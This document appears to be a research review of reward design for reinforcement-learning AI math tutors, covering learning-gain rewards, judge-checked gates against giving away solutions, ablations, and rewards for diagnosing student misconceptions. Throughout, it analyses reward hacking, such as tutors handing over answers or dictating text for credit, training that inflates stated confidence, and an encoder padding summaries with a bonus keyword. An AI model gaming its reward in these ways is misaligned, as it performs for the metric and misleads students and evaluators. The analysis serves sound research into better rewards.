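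Normalised gain was used as a reward for computer tutors long before language models. Chi, VanLehn and Litman (2010), in *The More the Merrier?*, used it to train a physics tutor that chose whether to elicit each step from the student or tell it. They trained a second version with a reward that rose as the gain fell. Of the 57 college students who completed the study, 29 worked with the first version and 28 with the second. Both versions elicited about 76% of the steps, but they differed in when they elicited and when they told. After adjustment for pre-test scores, the first group scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on the post-test, a large difference. However, a tutor trained towards low gains is a weak comparison, and the pre-test and post-test were identical, so the study did not measure transfer to new problems.

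The measure can also rank a student who gained fewer points above one who gained more. *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (2023) gives an example with a test worth 8 points. A child who starts with 6 points and achieves 75% of the possible improvement gains 1.5 points, while one who starts with 2 points and achieves 30% gains 1.8. *A Generalized Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Modeling Heterogeneous Student Pedagogical Strategies* (2024) describes a tutor trained on the logs of 2,716 students, with a reward that divides the gain by the square root of the possible improvement instead. With test scores expressed as fractions of the total, this reward gives the two children 0.375 and 0.26, which are much closer than 0.75 and 0.30.

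This matters less for EDUARDO because all the dialogues in a group concern the same problem and share one pre-test score. If the update compares rewards within the group and divides by their spread, as GRPO does, the starting rate cancels out among dialogues with positive gains. The starting rate still affects how a gain compares with EDUARDO's fixed penalty.

### Two gates and a length discount

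A dialogue earns its gain only if it passes two gates, yes-or-no conditions that an LLM judge checks. One requires the tutor to be factually correct, and the other forbids it to hand over the solution. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \Delta \cdot \gamma & \text{if the dialogue passes both gates and } \Delta > 0 \\ \Delta & \text{if it passes both gates and } \Delta \le 0 \\ -0.2 & \text{if it fails either gate} \end{cases}$$

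where γ is a discount for length, between 0 and 1. A dialogue with a gain of 0.40 and no over-long messages earns 0.40. If the tutor gave the solution away, the same dialogue earns −0.2.

The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, reads the problem, the correct answer and the conversation as the student saw it. It votes three times on each gate, and the majority decides. For the handover gate, it must reject a tutor that states the final answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has attempted anything, or lays out the whole solution and leaves only arithmetic. It must quote the message that broke the rule. The tutor may name a method after the student makes an attempt, and may demonstrate on a different example.

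Studies of human tutoring support this order. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) reviews these studies and reports that explanations are most effective after a student gets stuck, but that confusion becomes harmful if it lasts until the student is frustrated or bored. The gate covers only the first point, because a tutor can pass it and still leave a student stuck for too long.

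Under the correctness gate, the judge must reject a tutor that makes false statements, confirms a wrong step, leaves a student's error uncorrected at the end, dictates text for the student to repeat, or never engages with the problem. The rules on dictation and engagement correspond to the two shortcuts seen in development. The judge does not consider teaching style or the strength of hints at this gate, though the handover gate can reject a hint that gives away the key step.

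Long messages reduce a positive reward. Each tutor message has a budget of 150 tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. For a message of *t* tokens over a budget of *T*, the factor is

$$d = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{t - T}{T}\right)^2}$$

A message of 225 tokens gets a factor of 0.8 and one of 300 tokens a factor of 0.5. The average over the dialogue weights each message by its length, so adding short filler messages does little to offset a long one. For one message of 300 tokens and three of 20, the weighted average is (300 × 0.5 + 60 × 1) / 360 = 0.58, whereas a plain average would be 0.88. The tutor's private reasoning has a separate factor, with a budget of 512 tokens per message, and γ is the product of the two. The discount does not apply to losses, since multiplying a loss by 0.5 would make it smaller and reward long-winded failures.

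The gates resemble the "hard" rule of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, under which a rejected dialogue lost its whole solve rate and received a fixed penalty. The formula has nearly the same form, with a penalty of 0.2, but stating the answer no longer raises the gain that the tutor loses by failing the gate. *PEARL* (2026) applies its gates at a lower level, to the reward for each teaching criterion.

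With a fixed penalty of −0.2, giving the answer away can earn the tutor slightly more than an accepted dialogue that confuses the student. If the student could already solve half of such problems and solves only a quarter after the dialogue, the tutor receives −0.25.

Macina and colleagues used this same reward for tutors with 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion parameters. Each update uses 16 dialogues for each of 16 problems. A typical run takes 10 to 12 hours and has 100 updates, which use 25,600 dialogues and about 410,000 test attempts in total.

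### Why the gates were still needed

Macina and colleagues ran an ablation to check whether the new test alone was enough to stop tutors from telling. They removed one part of the recipe at a time, retrained the 4B tutor, and ran each version on 494 problems kept out of training, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as a new judge.

| Version of the 4B tutor | Gain on the new problem (95% interval) | Dialogues that disclose the solution | Message beats the human teacher's |
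|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | +0.25 (0.21 to 0.29) | 31% | 78% |
| Without gates | +0.23 (0.20 to 0.27) | 61% | 65% |
| Without near transfer | +0.23 (0.19 to 0.27) | 47% | 56% |
| Without masking | +0.24 (0.20 to 0.27) | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |

The last column comes from MathDial, a collection of dialogues by human teachers. The researchers cut 500 of the dialogues off in the middle and had the tutor write the next message. They then used the MathTutorBench scoring model to compare that message with the teacher's. Whether the scoring model is valid is a separate question.

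The gains are practically the same in all four versions, although the share of dialogues with disclosure ranges up to 61%. Without gates, the masked test removed the benefit of telling but did not penalise it, so the tutor did not learn to stop. If a dialogue in which the tutor tells earns +0.23 and one in which it asks earns about the same, the advantages favour neither, and training does not correct the tutor's initial habit of telling. Macina and colleagues conclude that a learning-gain reward does not by itself separate teaching from telling.

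The length discount may even have slightly favoured telling. On the held-out problems, the full recipe averaged 544 tokens of private reasoning per message, over the budget of 512, while the version without gates averaged 398.

Once telling is neutral, a small penalty is enough to discourage it. Let *g* be the gain that both kinds of tutoring produce, and *q* the probability that the judge rejects a dialogue. The average reward is then *g* − *q*(*g* + 0.2), so hinting leads by

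$$(q_{\text{tell}} - q_{\text{hint}})(g + 0.2)$$

With *g* = 0.24, and a judge that rejects 30% of telling and 10% of hinting, the lead is 0.2 × 0.44 = 0.088. With the same judge, the invented example for TutorRL, where telling raised the solve rate by 0.40, needed a penalty above 2.0. Here any penalty works as long as the judge rejects telling more often than hinting. This is a good argument for using gates instead of a tuned λ, but the old trade-off would return if the student model learnt more from being told than from hints.

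With the full recipe, the disclosure rate was still 31%, about half the rate without gates but several times that of the best commercial models. The training judge and the evaluation judge are different models, so some of these dialogues may have passed the gate during training, and the policy can't learn to avoid disclosures that the gate doesn't catch.

Macina and colleagues attribute the fall in disclosure to the gates and the better performance on outside dialogues to the near-transfer test. The table suggests that the near-transfer test reduced disclosure too. With the gates but without that test, the disclosure rate was 47%, well above the interval for the full recipe (27% to 35%). This version tested the student on the tutored problem itself, so the tutor could again earn reward by telling him an answer that he then repeated in his own words, and the gates had to counteract that incentive.

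Macina and colleagues flag the 13% disclosure rate without masking, the lowest in the column, as unreliable. In that version, 27% of tutor messages reached the student empty because the private reasoning had used up the token limit, and 40% of the dialogues broke off early. Empty messages lower the disclosure rate because they cannot disclose anything. The untrained 4B model has the same problem, with 70% of its messages empty, so its 17% disclosure rate is not a valid baseline for the 31% after training.

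The ablation used one training run per version, at one model size. The intervals in the table cover variation between problems but not between training runs, which may well be large given how irregular the TutorRL results were across penalties. The difference between 31% and 61% is probably real, but the exact contribution of masking is unknown.

### A student that hardly notices the difference

The narrow range of gains is also a problem for the test. Before any tutor training, Qwen3-14B disclosed the solution in 98% of dialogues and produced a gain of +0.19, while Gemini 3.1 Pro disclosed it in 5% and produced a gain of +0.21. If the test measured learning well, two such different tutors would probably differ more in their gains.

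Part of the explanation is that the student model improves by itself. It opens the dialogue with an attempt, keeps working, and carries its own text into the test. When the tutor was the untrained 4B model, whose messages were mostly empty, the student still gained 0.10. This is the closest these results come to a control without a tutor, and it suggests that much of a typical gain of 0.2 has little to do with tutoring. Macina and colleagues similarly call the simulated gain a weak instrument for ranking tutors, and use it only as evidence that training improved what it optimised.

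People seem to be more sensitive to telling. VanLehn (2007) recounts a study by Wood and Middleton of young children learning to assemble a puzzle. Three of the tutors mostly showed the child how to assemble the whole puzzle and then asked the child to do it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". The children learnt most from tutors who gave them just enough information to move forward. In another study VanLehn describes, college students who participated more in the dialogue scored higher afterwards, but this is a correlation, and able students may simply talk more. If telling does harm human learning, a test on which it neither helps nor hurts understates the harm, and the handover gate partly makes up for this.

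### Results for the largest tutor

EDUARDO-27B started as Qwen3.8-27B, which was already a competent tutor. The table's rows on gain, disclosure and correctness come from full dialogues with the training student. Eedi is a second collection of tutoring dialogues, which the researchers cut and continued as they did with MathDial.

| Measure | Qwen3.8-27B (untrained) | EDUARDO-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
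|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on the new problem | +0.22 | +0.29 | +0.21 |
| Dialogues that disclose the solution | 9% | 9% | 5% |
| Factual correctness (1 to 5) | 4.77 | 4.56 | 4.85 |
| Beats the teacher's message, MathDial | 82.4% | 89.2% | 74.6% |
| Beats the teacher's message, Eedi | 84.3% | 82.3% | 78.7% |
| Private reasoning per message, MathDial (tokens) | 501 | 289 | 517 |

EDUARDO's gain on the new problem is the highest of any tutor tested, but it was the only one that had trained with this student model. Disclosure did not change. Factual correctness fell slightly despite the correctness gate, and on Eedi the trained tutor did a little worse than its base model. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged correctness for all the tutors, including itself, so its own score of 4.85 is self-assigned. On MathDial, it also rated EDUARDO's teaching slightly below its own, at 3.74 against 3.85, while the MathTutorBench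 scoring model rated EDUARDO's much higher than Gemini's.

The smaller tutors improved more because they had more room to improve. On MathDial, the 4B tutor beat the human teacher in 78% of cases after training, up from 30%, and the 9B tutor in 82%, up from 38%. The 14B tutor rose only from 70% to 71%, but its disclosure rate fell from 98% to 32%.

A further comparison used a different student and a different kind of test. Zhang, Ross and colleagues, in *When Help is Unhelpful*, built TutorMoments from transcripts of human tutors working with American schoolchildren. Experienced teachers marked moments that called for more support (scaffolding) or for a harder demand on the student (rigour). A language model takes over as tutor at such a moment and writes three messages, and a judge decides whether it did what the moment called for without helping too much. The models ran once with a plain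 instruction to tutor well and once with the benchmark's criteria in the prompt. Macina and colleagues report these scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the plain prompt first in each cell:

| Tutor | Scaffolding | Rigour | Avoids helping too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (untrained) | 0.60 / 0.90 | 0.31 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.81 |
| EDUARDO-27B | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.44 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.83 / 0.98 | 0.48 / 0.92 | 0.67 / 0.97 |

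With the plain prompt, EDUARDO leads on scaffolding and on avoiding too much help, and comes second to Claude Opus 4.8 on rigour. When the prompt includes the criteria, Claude and two Gemini models overtake it on rigour and on avoiding too much help. Even the untrained Qwen model, given the criteria, does better on both than EDUARDO does without them. Training still made good behaviour the default, which matters because few users write such instructions. It also shortened the tutor's private reasoning, which the length discount directly encouraged. With the plain prompt, EDUARDO used about 155 tokens of reasoning per message, against about 370 for Claude and 970 for its own base model.

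Scores can be safely compared only within the table. Using their own judge and simulated student, Zhang and colleagues scored Claude Opus 4.8 with a plain prompt at 0.62 for scaffolding and 0.21 for rigour. Macina and colleagues obtained much higher scores, 0.83 and 0.48, on a smaller set of moments.

The two teams use the same list of 13 teaching moves, so it is possible to see what training changed:

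| Share of the tutor's moves (plain prompt) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking for an explanation or justification | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers or steps | 15.5% | 2.2% |

The handover gate accounts for most of the fall in the last two rows. The reward has no term for justification, however, and Macina and colleagues think its rise emerged from optimisation. In one of their examples, the student has to say which of two sequences is arithmetic, one that adds 2 each time or one that doubles. The untrained model explains the difference and tells the student which option to check, whereas EDUARDO asks for the key difference and the student explains it. A student's written explanation is exactly what remains after masking, so the test is a plausible cause of the rise.

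Another possible cause is that training made the tutor follow advice from its instructions even when the prompt no longer contains it. During training, the instructions were to let students choose the method and the next step, with the explanation that students remember best what they "put into their own words". Comparing the moves of tutors trained with and without the mask would help to decide between the two causes, but the comparison of moves used the 27B tutor and the ablation used the 4B one.

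Guiding questions increased the most, and they are the least impressive move. Zhang and colleagues define them as leading or step-by-step prompts that funnel the student towards a particular answer without asking for a justification. "What is 9 + 3?" is one. In another example from Macina and colleagues, a sequence starts 2, 6 and triples each time. EDUARDO asks for the second term, then for the rule, then what to do to 6. The student supplies every number, but only by following steps the tutor has chosen. Training probably replaced some of the tutor's explanations with questions of this kind.

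The tutor stopped asking the student to work independently, because nothing in a single-problem dialogue rewards doing so. Encouragement stayed rare, at about 2% of moves, because neither the gain nor the gates reward it.

### What the masked transcript shares with memory

Macina and colleagues justify the mask with research finding that people retain what they produce better than what they passively read. The mask makes this difference absolute by removing everything the student model was told and keeping everything it wrote.

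A person falls somewhere in between. A student who hears a clear explanation of why adding 3 undoes a −3, and answers only "oh, right", may remember the explanation, but it earns no credit under the masked test. Similarly, if the tutor asks whether to add or subtract and the student writes "add", the notes contain that word without the question. The test therefore favours tutors whose students write self-contained sentences. Those sentences hold everything the model has learnt, but they are at most a sign of what a person has learnt.

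The student model is also tested immediately, with an exact transcript of what it wrote, whereas a person who wrote a good explanation on Monday may have forgotten it by Friday. This makes the test somewhat easier than most exams, which do not allow notes. *PedagoReLearn* (2026) uses a simulated tutor that can teach, quiz or review to examine what tutors learn from reinforcement learning when nothing in the system represents forgetting. A student model with a perfect record of what it wrote has little need for review, so a reward based on its performance gives the tutor little incentive to offer any.

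The reward also depends on a single student model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which makes its own errors instead of role-playing a student with scripted misconceptions. Macina and colleagues consider this an advantage, but concede that such a model lacks a person's working memory, feelings and developmental misconceptions, and that a tutor may adapt to its particular weaknesses. They suggest training with several different student models. The experiments use only math problems and test only near transfer, to problems similar to those tutored. The results don't show whether the method would work for writing or history, where it is hard even to define a variant with "the same solution structure."

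A more realistic simulated student would not remove the need for a good test. *StudentSim* (2026) trains a simulated chess student and uses it to reward a tutor. The student starts from a real player's recorded mistake, reads the tutor's guidance and proposes another move in the same position. A chess engine then measures how much better the new move is. This again tests the student on the tutored problem while it can still see the tutor's guidance. Even if the simulator closely resembles real players, a tutor that names the best move should score well unless another part of the reward prevents it.

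When the students are people, researchers can test them later or on other material. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms. Among students who went on to the next unit on the same day, those who had worked with Google's LearnLM were about 10 percentage points more likely to transfer what they had learnt than those who had received fixed hints (interval 5 to 15). *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes an experiment in which more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee took a test one week later on material they had and had not practised. Neither test needs a mask, because the students rely on whatever they remember of the tutor's words and their own.

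## Rewarding an accurate diagnosis of the student's error

A student who turns 3x − 3 = 9 into 3x = 6 may have miscalculated 9 + 3, or he may believe that a term keeps its sign when it moves to the other side, which gives 9 − 3 = 6. A tutor can usually tell which by asking "How did you get 6?" A student who miscalculated will probably start to say that he added 3, then notice that this makes 12. A student with the false rule will say that he moved the −3 across, and he still has to learn why that gives a wrong equation.

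A tutor that asks this question learns something it needs to know. Whether training makes the tutor ask it more often depends on whether the reward reflects what the tutor learnt.

### What an outcome reward pays for

A reward for the student's final result credits a diagnosis only if the diagnosis changes that result. Suppose the tutor can either ask the student to check his line or explain how to undo a subtraction, with these invented solve rates:

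| Help | Student who slipped | Student with the false rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ask him to check the line | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Explain how to undo a subtraction | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The explanation works at least as well for both students, so a tutor that always explains earns as much reward as one that first diagnoses the error. The solve rate doesn't reflect that the student who slipped sat through a lesson he didn't need.

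Diagnosis starts to raise the tutor's reward when the wrong help does harm. If the two causes were equally common, and an unnecessary explanation confused the student who slipped and lowered his solve rate to 0.6, always explaining would give an average solve rate of 0.65, while choosing the right help would give 0.75. This 0.10 difference is hard to detect in a single dialogue, because with eight attempts chance alone typically moves a measured solve rate of 0.7 by about 0.16. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also give every tutor message in a dialogue the same advantage, so the diagnostic question gets no more credit than any other message.

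Reinforcement learning does not appear to have taught their own tutor to diagnose errors. On the MathTutorBench test of locating a student's mistake, the tutor scored 0.39 before this training and 0.35 to 0.36 afterwards. A version trained by imitation scored 0.45.

Locating a mistake is also easier than explaining it. A tutor can point to 3x = 6 without knowing why the student wrote it. In *MisconceptDialogue*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on both tasks. Mistral-7B was the best at judging whether an answer in the MathDial dialogues was right, but the worst at naming the misconception behind an error. Qwen3.5-9B was the best at naming misconceptions but third at judging answers. A reward for spotting errors may therefore do little to improve diagnosis.

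### When a wrong diagnosis works as well as the right one

Lee, Woo and colleagues also tested how much a correct diagnosis helps. They wrote 106 scenarios, each with a problem, a wrong answer and the misconception that produced it. GPT-5-mini played the student and was told to hold that misconception. The same five models tutored it for up to five turns. The student then attempted a new problem, and a judge model decided whether the answer showed correct understanding. The researchers call the share of successes the remediation success rate.

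In one condition the tutor received the correct diagnosis, and in another it received no information about the error. In a third the researchers deliberately gave it a wrong diagnosis, which would be hard to justify with real children. Three judge models scored each set of 530 dialogues:

| What the tutor received | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
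| Correct diagnosis | 76.6% | 71.3% | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| No information | 78.5% | 69.6% | 73.8% | 74.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 80.8% | 74.5% | 77.9% | 77.7% |

The wrong diagnosis outperformed the correct one by 3.6 points, but this is not good evidence that misinformation helps, because the 95% interval for the difference, based on GPT-5-mini's verdicts, runs from −0.2 to +8.7 points. The same interval almost rules out a benefit from the correct diagnosis. The wrong diagnosis was always of the same broad type (factual, procedural or conceptual) as the correct one, so the result applies to identifying the exact misconception, not to diagnosis in general.

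The researchers consider four explanations. Information about the error may add little in a setting like this one. The tutors may not use the diagnosis. The simulated student may recover after any reasonable tutoring, whether or not it addresses the misconception, or the judge may not be sensitive enough to detect the difference. They think it most likely that the tutors didn't use the diagnosis, the student recovered anyway, or both.

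To check whether the tutors had merely overlooked the diagnosis, the researchers put it at the start of the prompt and told the tutors to address it directly. In 1,060 new dialogues, success averaged 81.7% with the correct diagnosis and 82.1% with the wrong one, but the effect varied by model. Llama-3.1-8B did 14.2 points worse with the wrong diagnosis, which suggests it was using the information, while Mistral-7B did 7.5 points better. With 106 dialogues in each cell, some of this variation is chance.

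The simulated student is the more likely weak point. It solved only 6.6% of the new problems with a misconception and no tutoring, and 98.1% without a misconception, so it does follow its instructions. But those instructions also allow it to show understanding gradually if the tutor is effective. GPT-5-mini could already do the mathematics correctly and had to judge when the tutoring was good enough for it to drop the misconception, so it could recover without help that dealt with its particular error. However, success varied by 21 points between the student profiles, which differed in knowledge and cooperativeness, so the student did not recover equally easily in every role.

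The judge models are a less likely cause of the small spread. On 200 dialogues that people also rated, they agreed with the majority of the human raters in 90% to 98% of cases. In a related experiment with 2,250 dialogues, a program that looks for the exact answer credited 42.1%, while GPT-5-mini credited 81.3%, mainly because it accepted paraphrases and evidence of sound reasoning. But the stricter program also found only a 3-point spread between six ways of informing the tutor, which ranged from no information to the correct diagnosis with a recommended strategy.

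Reward design depends on which explanation is right. If the tutors ignore the diagnosis, training could teach them to use it. If the student recovers regardless, an outcome reward based on that student cannot teach diagnosis, because dialogues that start from right and wrong diagnoses earn the same reward on average. A developer can check this before training by repeating the swap and giving the tutor a wrong diagnosis. If the reward does not fall, the developer needs either a different student, one who abandons a false rule only when the tutor's help addresses it, or a reward that scores the diagnosis directly.

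Scoring a diagnosis directly requires a standard to compare it with. The standard can be a misconception someone has already identified, the student's later answers, or a judge's opinion.

### Agreement with a known misconception

When a script gives the simulated student its misconception, the software can check the tutor's diagnosis against the script. The tutor can choose from a list of labels and receive a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 for any other. Current models could improve a lot on this kind of task. Lee, Woo and colleagues tested models on 220 examples with 55 possible labels. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly 54.5% of the time, and Mistral-7B did so 25.5% of the time with its best prompting method. Random choice would be correct about 2% of the time.

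Even this simple check can reject correct answers. Mistral-7B initially scored zero with three of the five prompting methods because it added a number or a description to the label code, and the program accepted only the code itself. The scores rose to between 21% and 26% once the researchers extracted the code. If all eight answers in a group had scored zero during training, the tutor would have learned nothing from them.

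The examples must also include students who are right. The researchers found that when the models saw more of a conversation, they called 80% of the answers wrong, up from 56%. This looked like an improvement on two datasets that contain only wrong answers, but on MathDial, where three quarters of the answers are right, the share of correct answers the models recognised fell from 44% to 20%. A tutor trained only on errors could similarly learn to find a misconception in every student.

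In real conversations, the student's misconception isn't scripted, so people have to label it. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) uses 922 conversations from an online learning platform, which human tutors had labelled with 546 different misconceptions. Most labels occur only once. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to choose from the whole list, it ranked the right label first less often than a program that just counted shared keywords.

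In their system, a language model first writes a short guess at the misconception. A smaller model then turns the guess and all the labels into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and retrieves the labels closest to the guess. Finally, a language model ranks these candidates. With Claude, this last step moved the correct label into first place in 73 of 229 cases.

Rewarding a tutor for how close its guess is to the correct label allows partial credit, but closeness depends heavily on wording. In a trial on 20 conversations, a prompt with examples of good and bad labels shortened Claude's guesses from 57 words to 9 on average, and their average similarity to the correct label rose from 0.550 to 0.615. A tutor trained on this score might learn mainly to imitate the style of the labels. The system also matched "Believes gradient is the horizontal change rather than rise/run" to a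 student who had in fact confused the gradient with the point where the line crosses the y-axis. These two errors call for different lessons, even though their descriptions share most of their vocabulary.

Human labels can also be more specific than the evidence supports. In one conversation printed by Mitton and colleagues, a student has chosen 14 as the value of 7². The human tutor explains that 7² means 7 × 7, the student answers 49, and the conversation ends. The human label was that the student confuses squaring with doubling, while the trained model's guess was that the student multiplies the base by the exponent. Both rules give 14 because the exponent is 2, and the tutor never asked how the student got that answer. Asking for 7³ might have distinguished the two diagnoses, since someone who multiplies the base by the exponent would answer 21. A reward for agreeing with the label would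 have penalised the model, even though its diagnosis fits the conversation equally well.

### Scoring stated probabilities

When a student's error could have more than one cause, the tutor should be able to express doubt. It could state a probability for each possible cause and be scored once the true cause is known. The Brier score, which forecasters use for predictions such as the chance of rain, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Let *p* be the tutor's stated probability that the student has a false rule, and let *y* be 1 if the student has it and 0 if the student slipped. The loss is (*p* − *y*)², and the reward can be 1 minus the loss. With more than two causes, the loss is the sum of the squared differences for all the causes.

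Suppose 60% of the students who write 3x = 6 believe the false rule, the rest made a slip, and the tutor has seen only that line.

| Stated probability of the false rule | Loss if he has it | Loss if he slipped | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

The tutor does best by stating 0.6, which is what it has reason to believe. This holds for any true probability *q*, because the average loss is

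$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right is the penalty for stating something other than *q*, and it is zero when *p* = *q*. The second term is the uncertainty that remains even when the tutor is honest, and only more evidence can reduce it.

Simpler rewards don't give the tutor a reason to report its confidence honestly. Suppose it believes that a false rule caused the student's error with probability 0.6, and that one other cause has probability 0.4. If the tutor earns 1 for naming the right cause and 0 otherwise, it earns 0.6 on average by naming the false rule, however confident it claims to be. If it earns the probability that it gave to the true cause, it does better by overstating its confidence, because stating 0.6 for the false rule earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.60.

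The Brier score also rewards the tutor for asking how the student got the answer. Suppose 90% of students with the false rule reply to "How did you get 6?" by saying they moved the −3 across. Suppose also that 10% of those who slipped give the same reply when they try to reconstruct what they did. After that reply, the probability of the false rule is 0.54 / 0.58 = 0.93. After any other reply, it is 0.06 / 0.42 = 0.14. A tutor that states these probabilities has an average loss of 0.089, down from 0.24 before the question. The score improves whichever kind of help the tutor gives next, and even if the student would have recovered anyway.

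GRPO can undo the protection against confident guessing if all eight dialogues in a group involve the same student with the same cause. Suppose the tutor states 0.6 in four of them and 1 in the other four. The confident statement scores 0.16 higher if the student has the false rule and 0.64 lower if the student slipped. But GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group, which turns both gaps into advantages of +1 and −1. The confident statement gets +1 in 60% of groups and −1 in 40%, an average of +0.2, so training makes the tutor more confident than it should be. Without the division, the average would be 0.6 × 0.08 − 0.4 × 0.32 = −0.08, and training would discourage the guess. Drawing the student's cause separately for each dialogue in the group also solves the problem, because the large losses and small gains are then divided by the same number.

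A tutor can also give honest probabilities that don't help diagnose the student's error. If it always states 0.6 and never asks anything, its loss stays at 0.24, so a developer has to check whether the loss falls below what the overall frequencies alone would give. The score still requires someone to know the cause of the error, and human experts are often unsure. The human tutors who labelled the conversations for Mitton and colleagues rated the likelihood of each misconception as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, and the researchers kept only the conversations rated 75 or 100. A Brier score could use the doubtful ones as well, with the human tutors' rating in place of *y*.

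### Predicting the student's next answers

Labels are scarce, but every student who practises leaves a record of answers, and a good diagnosis should predict those answers. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025) turns this idea into a reward. One model, the encoder, reads 50 questions with the student's answers and writes a short summary of what the student knows. Another model, the decoder, uses only the summary to predict whether the student will answer each of 20 new questions correctly. The encoder's reward is the share of the decoder's predictions that are correct. The encoder does not talk to the student, but a tutor could use its summary as a diagnosis.

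The researchers used GRPO to train Gemma 3 12B as the encoder on 800 simulated students, each with known arithmetic skills and misconceptions, such as getting every multiplication by 9 wrong. Training improved predictions for 200 new students, with accuracy rising from 74% to 82% for those with three or more misconceptions and from 92% to 99% for those with none. The summaries also described students' skills more accurately, but training did not significantly change the share of real misconceptions they included or the number of false ones.

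The encoder could earn more reward without finding misconceptions because the decoder predicts only whether an answer will be right. Knowing which operations the student has mastered is often enough for that prediction. NeuralCDM, an established model that describes a student with one number per skill, reached 90% accuracy on the same kind of data. For one student, it gave 0.59 for addition, 0.53 for subtraction, 0.76 for multiplication and 0.23 for division. The student had mastered everything except division, but forgot to carry when adding and made mistakes with negative numbers and whenever a 6 was involved. These misconceptions affected the scores but could not be identified from them. The trained encoder's summary mentioned trouble with negative results and with multiplying by 6 or 7, but it missed the carrying error and wrongly called subtraction a general weakness.

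With real students, predicting whether answers will be right or wrong can be even less informative. In one of the paper's datasets, students answered 85% of the questions correctly, so a program that always predicts a correct answer is right 85% of the time.

A stricter reward would require the tutor to predict the student's exact answer. On 6x − 5 − 2x = 15, a student with the false rule should write 2.5, while one who slipped last time will probably write the correct answer, 5. From a diagnosis of "weak at equations", the tutor could predict only that the answer will be wrong. This reward works only if the possible causes of the error lead to different answers on the new question. For the student who thought that 7² was 14, 7³ would have been such a question.

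The tutor must not be able to influence the answers it has to predict. Berthon and van der Schaar assume that the student's knowledge stays constant while the model observes it, which is reasonable for a test but not for a lesson. If the reward counted correct predictions of the student's next message, the tutor could ask "What is 9 + 3?" and predict 12. With a simulated student, an easy solution is to put the test questions to a copy of the student from before the tutor gave any help.

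Berthon and van der Schaar also tried to steer the encoder toward misconceptions by giving a bonus of 1 to any summary that contained the word "misconception". One appendix describes the bonus as an addition to the accuracy reward, but another describes it as the only reward. After a few training steps, the share of summaries containing the word rose from under 80% to over 95%.

The researchers describe this as a way to shape higher-level teaching behaviour, but the experiment measured only whether the word appeared. "The student has no misconceptions" earns the full bonus, and so does a misconception that the encoder made up. The result does show that the model quickly adopts whatever wording the reward favours. To show better diagnosis, the researchers would have had to compare the summaries with the students' actual misconceptions, as they did for the accuracy reward, where they found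 no significant change.

### Rating the tutor's reasoning

An LLM judge can evaluate more than whether a message contains a particular word. In *REAT* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues use a judge to rate each tutor message on five criteria, including whether the tutor identified the student's actual misconception or the point where the student's reasoning got stuck. If any rating is too low, another model rewrites the message, so a kind tone can't make up for a missed misconception. The system stores lessons from well-rated messages and retrieves them in later conversations. It doesn't use the ratings to train the tutor, but they could serve as a reward.

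The judge in this system bases its ratings on an automatic description of the exchange, which includes the type of error. If the description labels a student's false rule as a slip, the judge gives a good rating to a tutor that makes the same mistake. A judge that reads only the conversation can tell whether a diagnosis is plausible, but in the case of 3x = 6, a false rule and a slip are both plausible causes.

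A tutor's messages may also say little about its diagnosis. "How did you get 6?" does not reveal what the tutor suspects. Lee, Bae and colleagues therefore had a judge read the private reasoning that their tutor writes before each message. Their method, PedagogicalRL-Thinking, adds a term to the penalised solve rate:

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + 0.75\,(r_{\text{ped}} - 1) + 0.3\,(r_{\text{think}} - 0.6)$$

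The new quantity, *r*_think, is GPT-4o-mini's rating of the reasoning, from 0 to 1. The last term therefore adds at most 0.12 to the reward and subtracts at most 0.18. Raising the rating from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.12 to the reward, about as much as one more correct attempt out of the student's eight. The threshold of 0.6 has no effect on the training signal because it lowers every reward in a group by the same amount.

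The judge's prompt gives equal weight to four criteria: whether the tutor considers the student's level, possible misconceptions and mental load; plans its teaching; connects concepts; and focuses on the student's understanding instead of just solving the problem. Misconceptions are thus only part of one criterion. The prompt doesn't state the student's misconception, so the judge can reward the tutor for thinking about possible causes but can't check whether it chose the right one.

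Lee, Bae and colleagues trained tutors with and without the new term. They used either ordinary tutoring instructions or instructions based on the mathematician George Polya's four steps: understand the problem, make a plan, carry it out and look back.

| Instructions | Reasoning rewarded | Gain in solve rate (points) | Responses that disclose the answer or a key step | Responses rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
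| Ordinary | No | 28.1 | 18.0% | 73.0% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 28.4 | 18.2% | 76.4% |
| Polya | No | 27.5 | 21.4% | 76.6% |
| Polya | Yes | 29.4 | 17.2% | 77.6% |

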